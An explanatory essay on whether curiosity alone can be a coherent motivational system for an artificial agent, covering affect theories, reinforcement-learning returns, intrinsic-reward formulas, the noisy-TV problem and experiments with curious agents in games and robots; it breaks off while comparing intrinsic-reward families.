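# Agents with a Single Drive: Is Curiosity Alone a Coherent Model of Motivation?

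## What does it mean for an agent to have only one affective dimension?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a program that plays a video game or a robot that cleans floors. Designers give most agents a task. Researchers have also built agents that explore without a task, driven only by a drive to learn, which they usually call curiosity. These agents raise a question for both engineering and psychology: could a single drive be a complete motivational system for a machine, filling the role that hunger, fear, affection and other motives together fill for an animal?

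The phrase "only one affective dimension" has at least three readings, and an argument that works for one can fail badly for another. We need to define some terms before we can distinguish them.

### Affect, valence, need and drive

Affect is a state, such as pain, relief or delight, that is good or bad for the agent and moves it to act. *There is no happiness in positive affect* (LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams, 2024) uses the word to cover everything from plain pleasure to moods such as irritability and emotions such as embarrassment. These states all have valence, meaning how good or bad they are on a scale from negative to positive.

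Psychologists disagree about whether affect has to be felt. *Toward a common theory for learning from reward, affect, and motivation* defines it as the conscious experience of emotion. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge thinks it can also be unconscious. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes an experiment in which thirsty people saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Their ratings of their own mood did not change. But they poured more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and would pay more for it after happy faces than after neutral ones, while angry faces reduced all three. Because happy and angry faces had opposite effects, Berridge counts the reaction as real affect and not just general arousal. People have feelings at other times, so the experiment can't show that a machine with no feelings could have affect. It is still a good reason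 to define affect by what it does, and to treat whether it is felt as a separate question.

A need is a variable that the agent must keep within limits to go on functioning, such as body water or battery charge. Its set-point is the level at which nothing is lacking. A drive is a standing source of motivation, such as hunger, that makes some outcomes rewarding. Berridge writes that from about 1900 to the 1970s, psychologists mostly thought of a drive as an unpleasant state caused by a bodily deficit, and of reward as the removal of that state. Curiosity never fitted this view well because, as *A Bio-inspired Motivational Decision Making System for Social Robots* notes in passing, no physiological shortage seems to be behind it. So if curiosity is to count as a drive, a drive can't require a bodily need.

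### How psychologists count affects

LaRowe and colleagues report that models in this tradition have had anywhere from one to eleven dimensions. *What does music express?* lists a one-dimensional model by the psychologist Duffy, but its single dimension is arousal (how activated a person is), not valence.

The most popular model of affect has two dimensions. When Russell (1980) proposed it in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, most researchers believed in six to twelve independent factors, such as sadness, anxiety and elation, though one would expect sadness and elation to be opposites. Russell proposed that two scales were enough, one from displeasure to pleasure and one from sleepiness to arousal, with emotion words arranged in a circle around them. Excitement falls between pleasure and arousal, directly opposite depression. In one test, 36 students placed eight feelings around a circle so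 that opposites faced each other. Ten produced exactly the predicted order, and so did the average over all 36.

Much of this evidence is about how people sort words, though Russell also analysed 343 people's reports of their current state. In *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion* (2003), Russell later named the underlying state core affect. It is a single blend of pleasure and arousal, which one can picture as a point moving on a map. LaRowe and colleagues recount that the psychologists who proposed a rotated version of Russell's axes eventually put one general scale, from unhappy to happy, at the top of a three-level hierarchy. This hierarchy comes close to a single affective dimension, but it still has two levels below the general scale.

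The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp classified emotions by brain system rather than by their position on scales. Electrically stimulating evolutionarily old regions beneath the cortex triggers distinct kinds of emotional behaviour in mammals, and the animals will learn to switch the stimulation on or off. Panksepp (2011), in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, lists seven such systems, capitalised to distinguish them from the everyday words: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY. SEEKING is the closest to curiosity. *Affect before diagnosis* describes it as an urge to explore, forage and pursue goals whose outcome is still unknown.

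An early experiment shows why Panksepp didn't classify behaviour by appearance alone. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* (Davis and Montag, 2019) describes how he used stimulation to make rats attack in two ways, with an angry assault on another rat or a quiet predatory bite at a mouse. The rats worked to turn off the stimulation that produced the angry assault, but worked to turn on the stimulation that produced the quiet bite, which researchers later traced to the SEEKING system.

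Panksepp's seven emotional systems do not include hunger and thirst. He puts these in a separate class of homeostatic affects, and the pleasures and displeasures of sensation in another. An animal with SEEKING alone would therefore lack the other six emotional systems as well as hunger and thirst. According to *The Emergence of Psychoanalytic Metaneuropsychology*, the neuropsychoanalyst Mark Solms regards the seven systems as drives in their own right. Davis and Montag say that it will take much more research to establish how many distinct primary affects there are.

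Panksepp's seven systems and Russell's two scales can both be right, because they answer different questions. Fear and anger are close together on Russell's scales because both are unpleasant and high in arousal, but in Panksepp's scheme they come from different circuits, and fear makes an animal flee while anger makes it fight. They do disagree about whether fear is a basic unit. Russell points out that a person afraid of falling freezes, while a person afraid of missing a flight speeds toward the airport, and he doubts that the two cases share much besides the name.

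### How a reinforcement-learning agent works

Curious machines are usually reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this process as a loop. At each step, the agent receives an observation and uses it to update its internal state. It then acts according to its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each situation. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a new observation and a new reward.

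The agent does not simply grab the largest reward in front of it. It tries to maximise the return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write it, for a task that never ends, as

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. Changing $\gamma$ can change the best behaviour even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose a robot can collect either a reward of 3 immediately or a reward of 10 after ten steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the later reward is worth about 3.5 now, so the robot should choose the 10. With $\gamma = 0.8$, it is worth about 1.1, so the robot should take the 3.

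The agent can't see the future, so it has to estimate the return. This estimate is the learned value. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following the policy. An agent that knew the true action values for the best possible policy would only have to pick the action with the highest value. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), reward measures immediate performance and value measures long-run performance, which is why an effective agent chooses by value. For example, a dull corridor gives no reward, but it has a high value if it leads to a charger.

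In this standard set-up, the reward is a scalar, meaning a single number at each step, however many factors went into it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* states that the reward signal defines the agent's goal. The reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be expressed as such a number, is disputed. The mathematics doesn't imply that the number is a feeling. Psychologists, confusingly, use "reward" both for things like food and drugs and for the pleasure and desire that go with them.

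The mathematics also doesn't specify where the reward number comes from. An extrinsic reward is for success at a task, such as scoring points in a game. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own learning or situation. Curiosity is the standard example. Roughly, a curious agent earns reward when its predictions turn out wrong, or when they are improving. Amin and colleagues distinguish methods that explore on intrinsic reward alone from methods that add an exploration bonus to the extrinsic reward. When an engineer adds a curiosity bonus to help a program find more points, curiosity serves the task, whereas an agent with only intrinsic reward pursues learning as its final aim.

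### Three robots and three claims

Three hypothetical robots are in the same large building. Each runs on a battery and needs cooling water, so a low charge is its version of hunger and a low water level is its version of thirst.

The curious robot is an example of an agent with one drive. It earns reward only for learning about the building. It can read its battery gauge, but a low battery does not in itself reduce its reward.

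The *summing robot* has three drives: hunger, thirst and curiosity. At every step it computes a reward for each, adds them up, perhaps with weights, and passes only the total to its learning algorithm. Such an agent has **many drives added into one reward**. A developed theory covers the bodily part of the sum. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* uses the psychologist Clark Hull's old idea that reward is the reduction of a drive, and feeds that reward into a learning algorithm. A light that predicts food can then acquire value even though the light itself doesn't reduce hunger, which Hull's original theory had trouble explaining.

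The *modular robot* has the same three drives but never adds them up. Its reward is a vector with one entry per drive. It learns a separate value for each entry, then chooses an action using a rule such as "deal with any need that is dangerously low, and otherwise explore".

The summing robot and the modular robot reach the same junction, both dangerously low on water. They can go to a tap, worth 3 for thirst, or an unexplored room, worth 4 for curiosity. With equal weights, and leaving later rewards aside, the summing robot explores the room. The modular robot follows its rule and drinks. If a designer doubled the summing robot's weight on thirst, it would drink too, so an observer couldn't tell which kind of robot it was from one choice. But it would explore again if the room were worth 7, because in a sum, enough of one thing can always make up for a lack of another.

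The remaining claim is that an agent feels along one scale from bad to good. The descriptions of the robots don't show whether any of them does, and this is the claim most often confused with the others.

Take the curious robot. It has one drive, but its states could still differ in two ways. Rapid learning might put it in a state that is pleasant and highly aroused, having nothing left to learn might be unpleasant and low in arousal, and repeated failure unpleasant and high. Programmers have built something similar. *Q-Learning with Basic Emotions* (2016) describes an earlier model in which arousal depends on uncertainty, and valence and arousal together define a single intrinsic reward. That is one reward with two affective variables behind it. (They are variables in a program, and nobody has to suppose that the program feels them.)

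The summing robot, too, could have more than one affective scale, even though its learning algorithm receives only a total. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey of 52 papers, classifies the roles that designers give artificial emotions. An emotion can alter the reward, alter the agent's state, adjust the settings of the learning process, bias the choice of action, or have no influence on behaviour. Only the first of these acts through the reward, so the number of numbers in an agent's reward is a poor guide to how many emotions it has.

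An agent could also have a single affective dimension without having a single drive or a single summed reward. The modular robot, for example, might track the average of how well its three drives are satisfied, on a scale from bad to good, but use only their separate values to make decisions. If the robot felt anything, that average could be the only thing it felt.

A system that maximises a single number can therefore still care about several things, as the summing robot does. People's ability to say how good they feel overall also doesn't show that their brains add everything into one reward, because the modular robot could give the same kind of report by reading its gauge.

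### Three standards of coherence

To call a motivational system coherent can mean several things, and a system can do well on one and miserably on another.

*Consistency* means that the agent's preferences do not contradict one another. A robot that preferred the kitchen to the hall, the hall to the laboratory and the laboratory to the kitchen would be inconsistent, and might circle between them forever. An agent that actually ranks its options by one expected return can't get into this loop, because if one number is larger than a second and the second is larger than a third, the first is also larger than the third. This is a low bar, since a robot with a pointless reward would meet it too.

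To be *sufficient*, the drive must also settle what the agent should do and keep it going in an open world, where situations arise that no designer listed in advance. A robot that receives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it does, has a return of 10 under every policy when $\gamma = 0.9$. Its preferences contain no contradiction, but they give it no reason to do one thing over another. A curious robot that earned reward only for wrong predictions would be in the same position if it ever learned to predict everything. The curious robot also needs to recharge its battery, and it has a reason to do so only if it can work out that a flat battery would end its learning.

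*Adequacy as a model* means that the system describes how animals and people are in fact motivated. This is a standard for theories of behaviour, and a machine can work well without meeting it. Panksepp's list is an obvious difficulty for the claim that curiosity alone is adequate in this sense, but not for an engineer who only wants a robot that keeps exploring. Adequacy can even conflict with consistency. People's preferences are sometimes circular, so an accurate enough model of human motivation might have to be inconsistent.

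## How is curiosity turned into a reward?

To build the curious robot, a designer has to represent learning as a number the robot can compute at every step. Researchers have proposed many such numbers since the early 1990s. If the robot has no other drive, which one the designer chooses largely determines what it does.

### The main formulas

The simplest intrinsic reward is the **prediction error** itself. The agent predicts an observation $\hat{x}_t$, receives the real one, $x_t$, and earns the gap between them:

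$$r_t = |x_t - \hat{x}_t|$$

*Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) traces the use of prediction error as a reward to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work. Other versions square the error or average it over several steps.

**Visit counts** need no predictions at all. If $N(s_t)$ is the number of times the agent has been in situation $s_t$, a common bonus is

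$$r_t = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s_t)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale. With $\beta = 1$, the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The form comes from Strehl and Littman's work on exploration in the 2000s. It rewards novelty, whether or not there is anything to learn. It also breaks down for a robot with a camera, which almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so that nearly every count stays at 1.

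**Random network distillation**, which Burda and colleagues published in 2019, is a practical way around this. The agent has two neural networks. The designer gives one of them, $f$, random weights and never changes it, so it turns each observation into a fixed list of meaningless numbers. The agent trains the other network, $\hat{f}$, to reproduce those numbers for the observations it has met. The reward is whatever mismatch remains:

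$$r_t = \lVert \hat{f}(x_t) - f(x_t) \rVert^2$$

Networks tend to be accurate on inputs like the ones they trained on and inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so a network's error on an image is a rough measure of how often the agent has seen similar images.

**Information gain** measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent gives each hypothesis $\theta$ about the world a probability $p_t(\theta)$ before the observation and $p_{t+1}(\theta)$ after it. The size of the change is

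$$r_t = \sum_\theta p_{t+1}(\theta)\,\log_2 \frac{p_{t+1}(\theta)}{p_t(\theta)}$$

Itti and Baldi (2006) called this quantity Bayesian surprise. Its average over the observations the agent might make equals the information gain, and Linke and colleagues include a proof of this.

Suppose the robot finds a coin and thinks it equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. Tails would show that the coin is fair, a gain of 1 bit. Heads would only raise the probability of a two-headed coin from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of about 0.08 bits. The robot expects tails with probability 1/4, so the expected information gain from the toss is about 0.31 bits. Once the robot is certain that the coin is fair, further tosses have an information gain of zero, even though it can't predict them.

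**Learning progress** is the fall in prediction error over time. In 2007 Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner used it to drive a robot dog, which moved on by itself to harder and harder situations. If $\bar{e}_t$ is the average error over a recent window and $\bar{e}_{t-\tau}$ the average over a window $\tau$ steps earlier, then

$$r_t = \bar{e}_{t-\tau} - \bar{e}_t$$

Schmidhuber's **compression progress**, from 2008, applies the same idea to everything the agent has ever observed. Let $C(m, h)$ be the number of bits the agent needs to store its history $h$ using model $m$. When the model improves, the agent earns the saving:

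$$r_t = C(m_{\text{old}}, h) - C(m_{\text{new}}, h)$$

An agent that has seen 1,000 digits alternating between 0 and 1 needs 1,000 bits to store them until it finds the pattern. It can then store a short rule instead, in perhaps 30 bits, and it earns a one-time reward of 970 for the bits saved. Any good predictor can also compress data by giving likely observations short codes, so compression progress and learning progress usually favour the same things.

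### A song, a code and a noise source

Suppose the curious robot is in a room with three loudspeakers. The first plays a song the robot knows perfectly, so the robot's prediction error is 0. The second plays a code it can learn, and its error falls from 4 to 2, 1 and 0.5 on successive visits. The third plays noise, and its error stays at 3.

An agent whose reward is its prediction error, and who knows what error to expect from each speaker, starts with the code because it expects an error of 4 there and only 3 from the noise. A second visit to the code would earn only 2, so the agent moves to the noise and stays there, earning 3 on each visit. The noise is the better choice under any discount factor, because no later visit to the code can earn more than 2. An agent that counts visits would do better, but it would still spend a third of its time on a song it already knows.

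The learning-progress agent behaves much closer to how we'd want a curious machine to behave. It has to sample each speaker twice before it can measure progress. It then finds that its prediction error has fallen by 2 for the code and by 0 for both the song and the noise, so it stays with the code and earns a further reward of 1 and then 0.5.

The agent has earned a total of 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, which is the starting error of 4 minus the final error of 0.5. The intermediate errors always cancel, so the agent can never earn more from a source than the error it started with, unless the source changes. If the error keeps halving, the agent will earn a little under 4 from the code over its whole life. After that, it can earn almost no reward from any of the three speakers.

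This state resembles boredom, except that the agent has no urge to escape it. The agent may wander at random or stand still, depending on how it was programmed to break ties. A larger building would delay this boredom, and one that kept changing might prevent it.

Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna-Q+ agent avoids the problem. Its bonus for a situation grows with the time since the agent was last there, so the agent keeps going back to check. This is useful if someone changes the song, but otherwise the agent earns reward forever for confirming what it already knew.

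### Why noise stays surprising

The noise speaker is a simple case of the noisy-TV problem, which Linke and colleagues credit to Schmidhuber's 2008 paper. Researchers have since tested the problem with a television in a simulated maze. A better model wouldn't solve it, and a few lines of algebra show why.

Define the surprise of an observation $x$ as $-\log_2 p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the agent's model gave it. Likely events have low surprise and unlikely ones high surprise. If the true probabilities are $q(x)$, the average surprise is

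$$-\sum_x q(x)\log_2 p(x) = -\sum_x q(x)\log_2 q(x) + \sum_x q(x)\log_2\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The last sum measures how wrong the model is, and learning can shrink it. With a perfect model, $p = q$, so every logarithm in the sum is $\log_2 1 = 0$ and the sum is zero. The remaining surprise is the entropy of the source, which learning cannot reduce because it depends only on $q$. Even with a perfect model, a fair coin therefore has an average surprise of 1 bit per toss, and a television that jumps at random between 1,024 equally likely images has 10 bits per jump, while the familiar song has none. Squared errors behave the same way, because the error of the best possible prediction equals the variance of the source.

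An agent rewarded for surprise is therefore doing what its reward encourages when it sits in front of the television, so the fault is in the reward.

In theory, learning progress removes the fault, because the entropy is the same before and after learning and cancels when the agent subtracts one error from the other. In practice, the errors on noise vary around 3, and a few low ones in a row look like progress. If single errors have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the averages of two separate windows of 8 errors has a standard deviation of 0.5, as large as the last real improvement on the code. Reducing this to 0.05 requires windows of 800 errors, which make the agent very slow to notice that it has learned anything.

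Information gain is also zero for a random source that the agent fully understands, such as the coin. But it is hard to compute, because an agent with a large neural network can't keep exact probabilities for every hypothesis about the world and has to approximate. Random network distillation partly avoids the problem of randomness because $f$ always gives the same output for the same image. The reward from a television with 1,024 images would eventually fade. With static that never repeats, every frame is a new input, so the reward fades only if the trained network learns to predict $f$'s output for static in general.

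### Fourteen rewards compared

Linke and colleagues tested such rewards on an agent with no extrinsic reward. To keep the test simple, they gave it a world with a single situation and several actions. Each action produces a number from a different source, and a separate learner predicts that source's average. The agent chooses which source to sample, and the researchers score it by the error across all the learners.

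Their basic problem has four sources. One is constant, two are noise around a fixed average, and one drifts slowly. A sensible agent samples all four, drops the constant one almost at once, drops the two noisy ones once it has learned their averages, and then mostly follows the drifting one, where its predictions always need updating. In one harder version, the sources swap roles after 50,000 steps. Another has eight sources, one of which makes occasional large jumps. The team compared 14 rewards over more than 50,000 combinations of settings, with 200 runs of each.

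The most important result concerns the learners rather than the rewards. Some learners had a fixed step size, so they always corrected their estimate by the same fraction of the latest error. On a noisy source, such a learner never stops adjusting its estimate in response to the noise. Other learners, which Linke and colleagues call introspective, raised their step size when their errors kept the same sign, which suggests there is something left to learn, and lowered it when the sign kept changing.

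With fixed step sizes, an agent rewarded for squared error went to the noise, as expected from the algebra. Rewarding learning progress worked better, but only one of twelve combinations of window settings produced the right behaviour. With introspective learners, none did, and the agent sampled all four sources about equally, seemingly because the learners adapted too fast for the windows to detect their progress.

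The best reward overall was one of the simplest. It is the amount by which the learner changes its estimate, which equals the step size times the prediction error:

$$r_t = \alpha_t\,|\delta_t|$$

With fixed step sizes, this reward also drew the agent to the noise. With introspective learners, the error on the noise stays high but $\alpha_t$ shrinks, and the reward shrinks with it. On the basic problem it gave the lowest average error, 0.108, although two other rewards came within 0.002 of it. Rewarding learning progress gave an error of 0.124, and rewarding squared error gave 0.292. The reward's advantage was clearer with eight sources, where it beat every other reward and random sampling. An approximation of Bayesian surprise did worse than random sampling there, because the agent sampled the jumping source almost all the time.

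A learner that can tell when to stop learning may therefore solve the noisy television problem, even with a crude reward. But this agent never had to travel to find something interesting, and Linke and colleagues don't claim to know whether the approach works in large environments.

The drifting source is also a strange thing to be curious about. It moves by random steps, so the agent keeps its estimate up to date but never understands the source any better. Tracking the source is right for an agent whose job is to keep errors low, but as a model of curiosity, it looks a lot like watching a television whose picture changes slowly and at random.

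### Is any of these rewards curiosity?

Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) argue in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* that intrinsic rewards miss what people ordinarily mean by curiosity. They focus on specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne had distinguished exploring to learn a particular thing from exploring to relieve boredom. Later writers called the second kind diversive curiosity.

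An intrinsic reward attaches to a situation the agent has already been in, so it encourages the agent to go back. By contrast, someone reading a detective novel who is curious about a suspicious butler reads on to find out what he did. She doesn't reread the page that made her curious, or the page that gave her the answer. *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (Ady, Günther and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a picture of a mug whose writing is partly out of view. A curious person turns the mug instead of staring at the side she can already see.

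The longer paper lists five properties that a curious machine should have:

- It acts to get at a particular thing that it knows it doesn't know.
- Its curiosity about that thing ends when it finds the answer.
- It seeks out situations that will make it curious, as people do when they buy mystery novels.
- Its curiosity also ends if something distracts it.
- Over the long run, its curiosity builds on what it already knows.

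The evidence for these properties in people is uneven. There is plenty of evidence for the first. In one study, more people took the stairs when a trivia question was posted beside a lift and its answer in the stairwell. Ady and colleagues admit that hardly anyone has tested whether curiosity stops when people get their answer. In one experiment they cite, people who had seen a blurred picture reported less curiosity if they then saw the clear version. In another, people curious about one trivia question were more likely to be curious about the next, whether or not they had received the first answer. Ady and colleagues interpret this as a new episode of curiosity in a mind still primed for it. That is plausible, but it makes the claim that curiosity stops rather hard to refute.

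Their criticism works best against agents that return to wherever they were last rewarded. An agent that plans ahead to maximise expected information gain would turn the mug, and it would stop once it had read the writing, because there would be nothing more to gain. Ady and colleagues acknowledge that some recent methods do plan towards new observations. But such a planner still has no attachment to its question, so it would drop the question about the butler as soon as a richer source of information came along.

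To show that their properties can work together, Ady and colleagues built an agent with the first three. It lives on an 11-by-11 grid. The central square, which stands for a bookshop, makes it curious, and the program then picks a target square near the top at random, which stands for the answer. While the agent is curious, it follows a temporary value function, $V_{\text{curious}}$, built from a penalty of 1 for every step short of the target. This takes it straight there, and the program then erases the function. A separate, lasting value function $V$ guides the agent the rest of the time. The agent updates $V$ in proportion to

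$$\delta = R + \gamma V(x') - \left[V(x) + V_{\text{curious}}(x)\right]$$

where $x$ is the current square, $x'$ the next one, and the external reward $R$ is always 0. Suppose $V$ is 0 everywhere and $V_{\text{curious}}$ at the centre is −3. Then $\delta = 3$, and with the step size of 0.01 that they used, the lasting value of the centre rises by 0.03. The target gains nothing in this way, because $V_{\text{curious}}$ is 0 there.

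Over 30 trials of 5,000 steps, the central square (the bookshop) ended up with the highest value, the targets (the last pages of particular books) stayed near 0, and the agent learned to head for the centre. But on a grid 101 squares wide, where the agent had no fixed place it regularly returned to, it could get stuck in an area that had gained value on the way to an old target. In one such trial it reached the bookshop only twice.

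The demonstration leaves out the hardest part, which is how a machine could notice, without help, that there is something in particular it doesn't know. The designers gave the agent a perfect map and told it when to be curious and where the answer was. The agent learned only its preference for the bookshop.

### Pleasant interest and unpleasant lack

The penalty in that agent reflects an old idea that curiosity is unpleasant. The economist and psychologist George Loewenstein described curiosity as a response to a gap between what one knows and what one wants to know. A novel that ends on a cliffhanger with no sequel, for example, is frustrating. The psychologist Paul Silvia has objected that there is little evidence that curiosity is unpleasant. The psychologist Jordan Litman accommodates both views by distinguishing curiosity as interest, a pleasant anticipation of learning, from curiosity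 as deprivation, an uncomfortable sense of lacking an answer.

The sign of the reward affects what the agent learns to do. Suppose an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent loses 1 at every step on which it is curious and earns 0 otherwise. It will find answers quickly, but it will also learn to avoid bookshops, because the surest way to avoid the penalty is never to become curious. This is why Ady and colleagues needed their unusual update. If the agent instead earns 1 for every step on which it is curious, it will visit the bookshop but put off reading the last page of a book for as long as it can. People seek out mysteries and also want them solved, so neither sign is enough by itself.

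The philosopher Peter Carruthers proposes that one mechanism produces both. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* first rejects the traditional view that curiosity is a desire to know something. A creature with that desire would need some idea of what knowing is, and it is controversial whether even monkeys have one. Yet monkeys and pigeons will give something up to find out early whether a reward is coming, even when they can't influence it.

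Carruthers also abandons his earlier view that a curious creature has a question in mind. Young rats learn a maze gradually, and their urge to explore it also fades gradually, but a simple question is either answered or not. A more complicated question could allow partial answers, but he doubts that a rat or a bee has one in mind.

In Carruthers's account, failing to recognise or predict something relevant produces a signal of ignorance. The signal triggers urges to look, approach or sniff, and makes those actions seem attractive. Learning is then rewarding, and it weakens the signal. Because the actions seem good or bad to some degree, an animal can weigh them against other concerns, such as fear of an approaching bear. When people come across a bad car accident, resisting the urge to look is unpleasant, while looking promises information. Carruthers thinks such mixtures explain why some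 researchers call curiosity a positive emotion and others a negative one.

This view is more compatible with intrinsic rewards than that of Ady and colleagues, who treat curiosity as either on or off and tie each episode to one unknown. A robot whose learning-progress reward fades as it maps its building looks quite like the rat in the maze. But the view depends heavily on what counts as "relevant." Carruthers describes a chimpanzee who looks up when the second-ranking male threatens the leader, because the outcome matters to her own social life. A robot with no concerns besides curiosity has no basis for treating one fight as more relevant than another.

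Curiosity could have two signs and still be one drive. Hunger is unpleasant and eating is pleasant, yet we count hunger as a single drive. The split between specific and diversive curiosity is a stronger reason to count two drives, because different things satisfy them. A bored robot should switch on any television it finds, while a robot curious about what is behind a particular door should walk past the television. Berlyne suspected that exploring out of boredom has quite different causes from curiosity. A designer who wants both in one robot has to decide how much each counts, which makes it a robot that sums two drives.

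## What can an agent do with a single drive?

An engineer can give an agent a single intrinsic reward, withhold every other reward and see what the agent learns to do, whether or not that reward is a good model of curiosity. Researchers have done this in video games, in simulated rooms and occasionally with a real robot arm. They have also tried single drives other than curiosity, and two of these keep an agent active even after it has nothing left to learn.

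### Games without a score

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reported the first large test of purely curious agents. It covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, a juggling task, a walking robot with eight joints, and two versions of a maze. In the main experiments, the researchers recorded the game's score only to measure how well the agents played, and never gave it to them as a reward.

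The reward was the squared prediction error. In most versions, the agent predicted the features of the next screen image rather than every pixel. The features are a list of numbers that a network computes from the image.

The choice of features mattered a great deal. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the errors. Features from a network with fixed random weights worked surprisingly well, as did features from a network that learned to tell, from two successive images, which action the agent had taken between them. These "inverse dynamics" features tend to keep whatever the agent can affect and drop the rest. The curious agent scored higher than a random one in 75% of the Atari games with inverse dynamics features, and in 70% with random features.

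Some of the curious agent's scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself, which is a higher standard than beating a random player. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. As more bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict. The curious agent therefore kept knocking out bricks and collected points as a by-product.

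Burda and colleagues also withheld the signal that tells an agent a game is over. Reinforcement-learning agents normally count no reward after that signal, so any agent that earns something positive at each step has a reason to stay alive. In Breakout, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score, and leaving the signal in would have made it hard to tell what curiosity had contributed. Without it, losing the last life is just one more event, after which the game restarts and the rewards continue. The curious agents learned to avoid dying anyway, because a restart took them back to an opening they had seen many times and could predict well. Dying was boring. (By the same logic, a curious agent would die on purpose in a game where death led somewhere new.)

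In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In Pong, where curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually grew so long that the program running the game began flashing random background colours and stopped responding.

But in some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent could do worse than a random one. Burda and colleagues say this happens when the score has little to do with what the agent explores, or when the agent explores inefficiently. They also suggest that curious agents succeed in other games because of how those games are designed. Designers put new things along the path of progress to keep people interested, so an agent that looks for new things in a game like Mario will make progress.

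The games contained nothing like a noisy television, so the researchers added one to a maze of nine rooms and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent also earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the farthest room. It never found the goal without curiosity, but with curiosity and no television it usually learned to get there every time. Adding the television slowed learning drastically, although some agents still reached the goal consistently after enough training. The experiment tested curiosity as an aid to a task, and without the reward at the goal, a curious agent would have had even less reason to leave the television.

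### Playing with objects

Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, wanted an agent that plays more like an infant. Their agent moves around a bare square room and sees through a forward-facing camera. It can push or twist an object only when the object is in view and close by. One network, the world model, infers an action from images taken before and after it. Another network predicts the world model's error over the next 40 steps, and the agent favours actions with high predicted error.

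The agent's behaviour developed in stages that nobody had programmed. It first learned how its own movements changed what it saw, and its world model's error fell. The error rose again when the agent began to seek out objects, whose movements are harder to predict. By the end it had an object in view and within reach 59% of the time, compared with 0.4% for an agent that acted at random. With two objects in the room, it later gathered them and played with both. An agent that looked only 20 steps ahead learned to play with one object but never with two together.

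All this play improved the agent's world model only slightly. When an object was within reach, the model identified pushes and twists correctly 44.4% of the time, compared with 39.8% for a model trained on random behaviour. Its average error in locating objects was 4.8 pixels, compared with 6. These gains are small for an agent that spent over a hundred times as long with the objects. There was also little else to draw the agent's attention, since nothing else in the room moved.

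### Agents that set their own goals

Neither of these agents tries to bring about any particular result, whereas a person playing with a ball might try to get it into a bucket. Some researchers therefore build agents that set their own goals and use learning progress to choose which ones to practise.

Suppose a robot arm has three possible goals. It touches a ball in 95% of its attempts, as it did last week. Its success at rolling the ball to a marked spot has risen from 20% to 35%. It has never managed to lift the ball. An agent that follows learning progress will practise rolling, because touching the ball is too easy for it to learn from and lifting it is, for now, too hard. Once it can roll the ball reliably, it will move on. Rolling the ball is an instrumental goal, not a second drive, because the agent pursues it only while learning from it. A single drive can therefore produce any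 number of goals.

Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2021), in *Intrinsically Motivated Exploration of Learned Goal Spaces*, tested self-set goals on a real robot arm with six joints. The arm could knock a tennis ball around a small arena filmed by a camera. A neural network compressed the camera images into a few numbers, and a goal was a set of values for those numbers. After each attempt, the robot stored the movement and its outcome. If it aimed to send the ball left and the ball went right, it had still learned a way to send the ball right.

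Over 5,000 attempts, the arm moved the ball to more places than an arm making random movements did. The difference was smaller than in simulation, partly because the ball was easy to move and the motors were imprecise. The random movements were also a strong baseline, because the researchers had built them from smooth trajectories that already carried the arm to many places.

But the robot in the main tests chose its goals at random. The researchers also tried more selective methods and found no advantage. This didn't surprise them, because the arena held only one ball and no distractions. So the experiment is good evidence for self-set goals, but not for using learning progress to choose among them.

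### Twenty-four drives compared

Many recent agents practise inside a learned world model that can simulate the results of their actions. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to compare 24 intrinsic rewards on equal terms. Each reward shapes only how the agent explores. The world model learns from whatever the agent encounters, and a separate policy then learns a task entirely inside that model. That policy's score shows how useful the exploration was.

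Rewards for single-drive agents fall into three families. Curiosity methods reward prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress. Entropy methods reward the agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in. Competency methods reward the agent for producing outcomes it can reliably tell apart.

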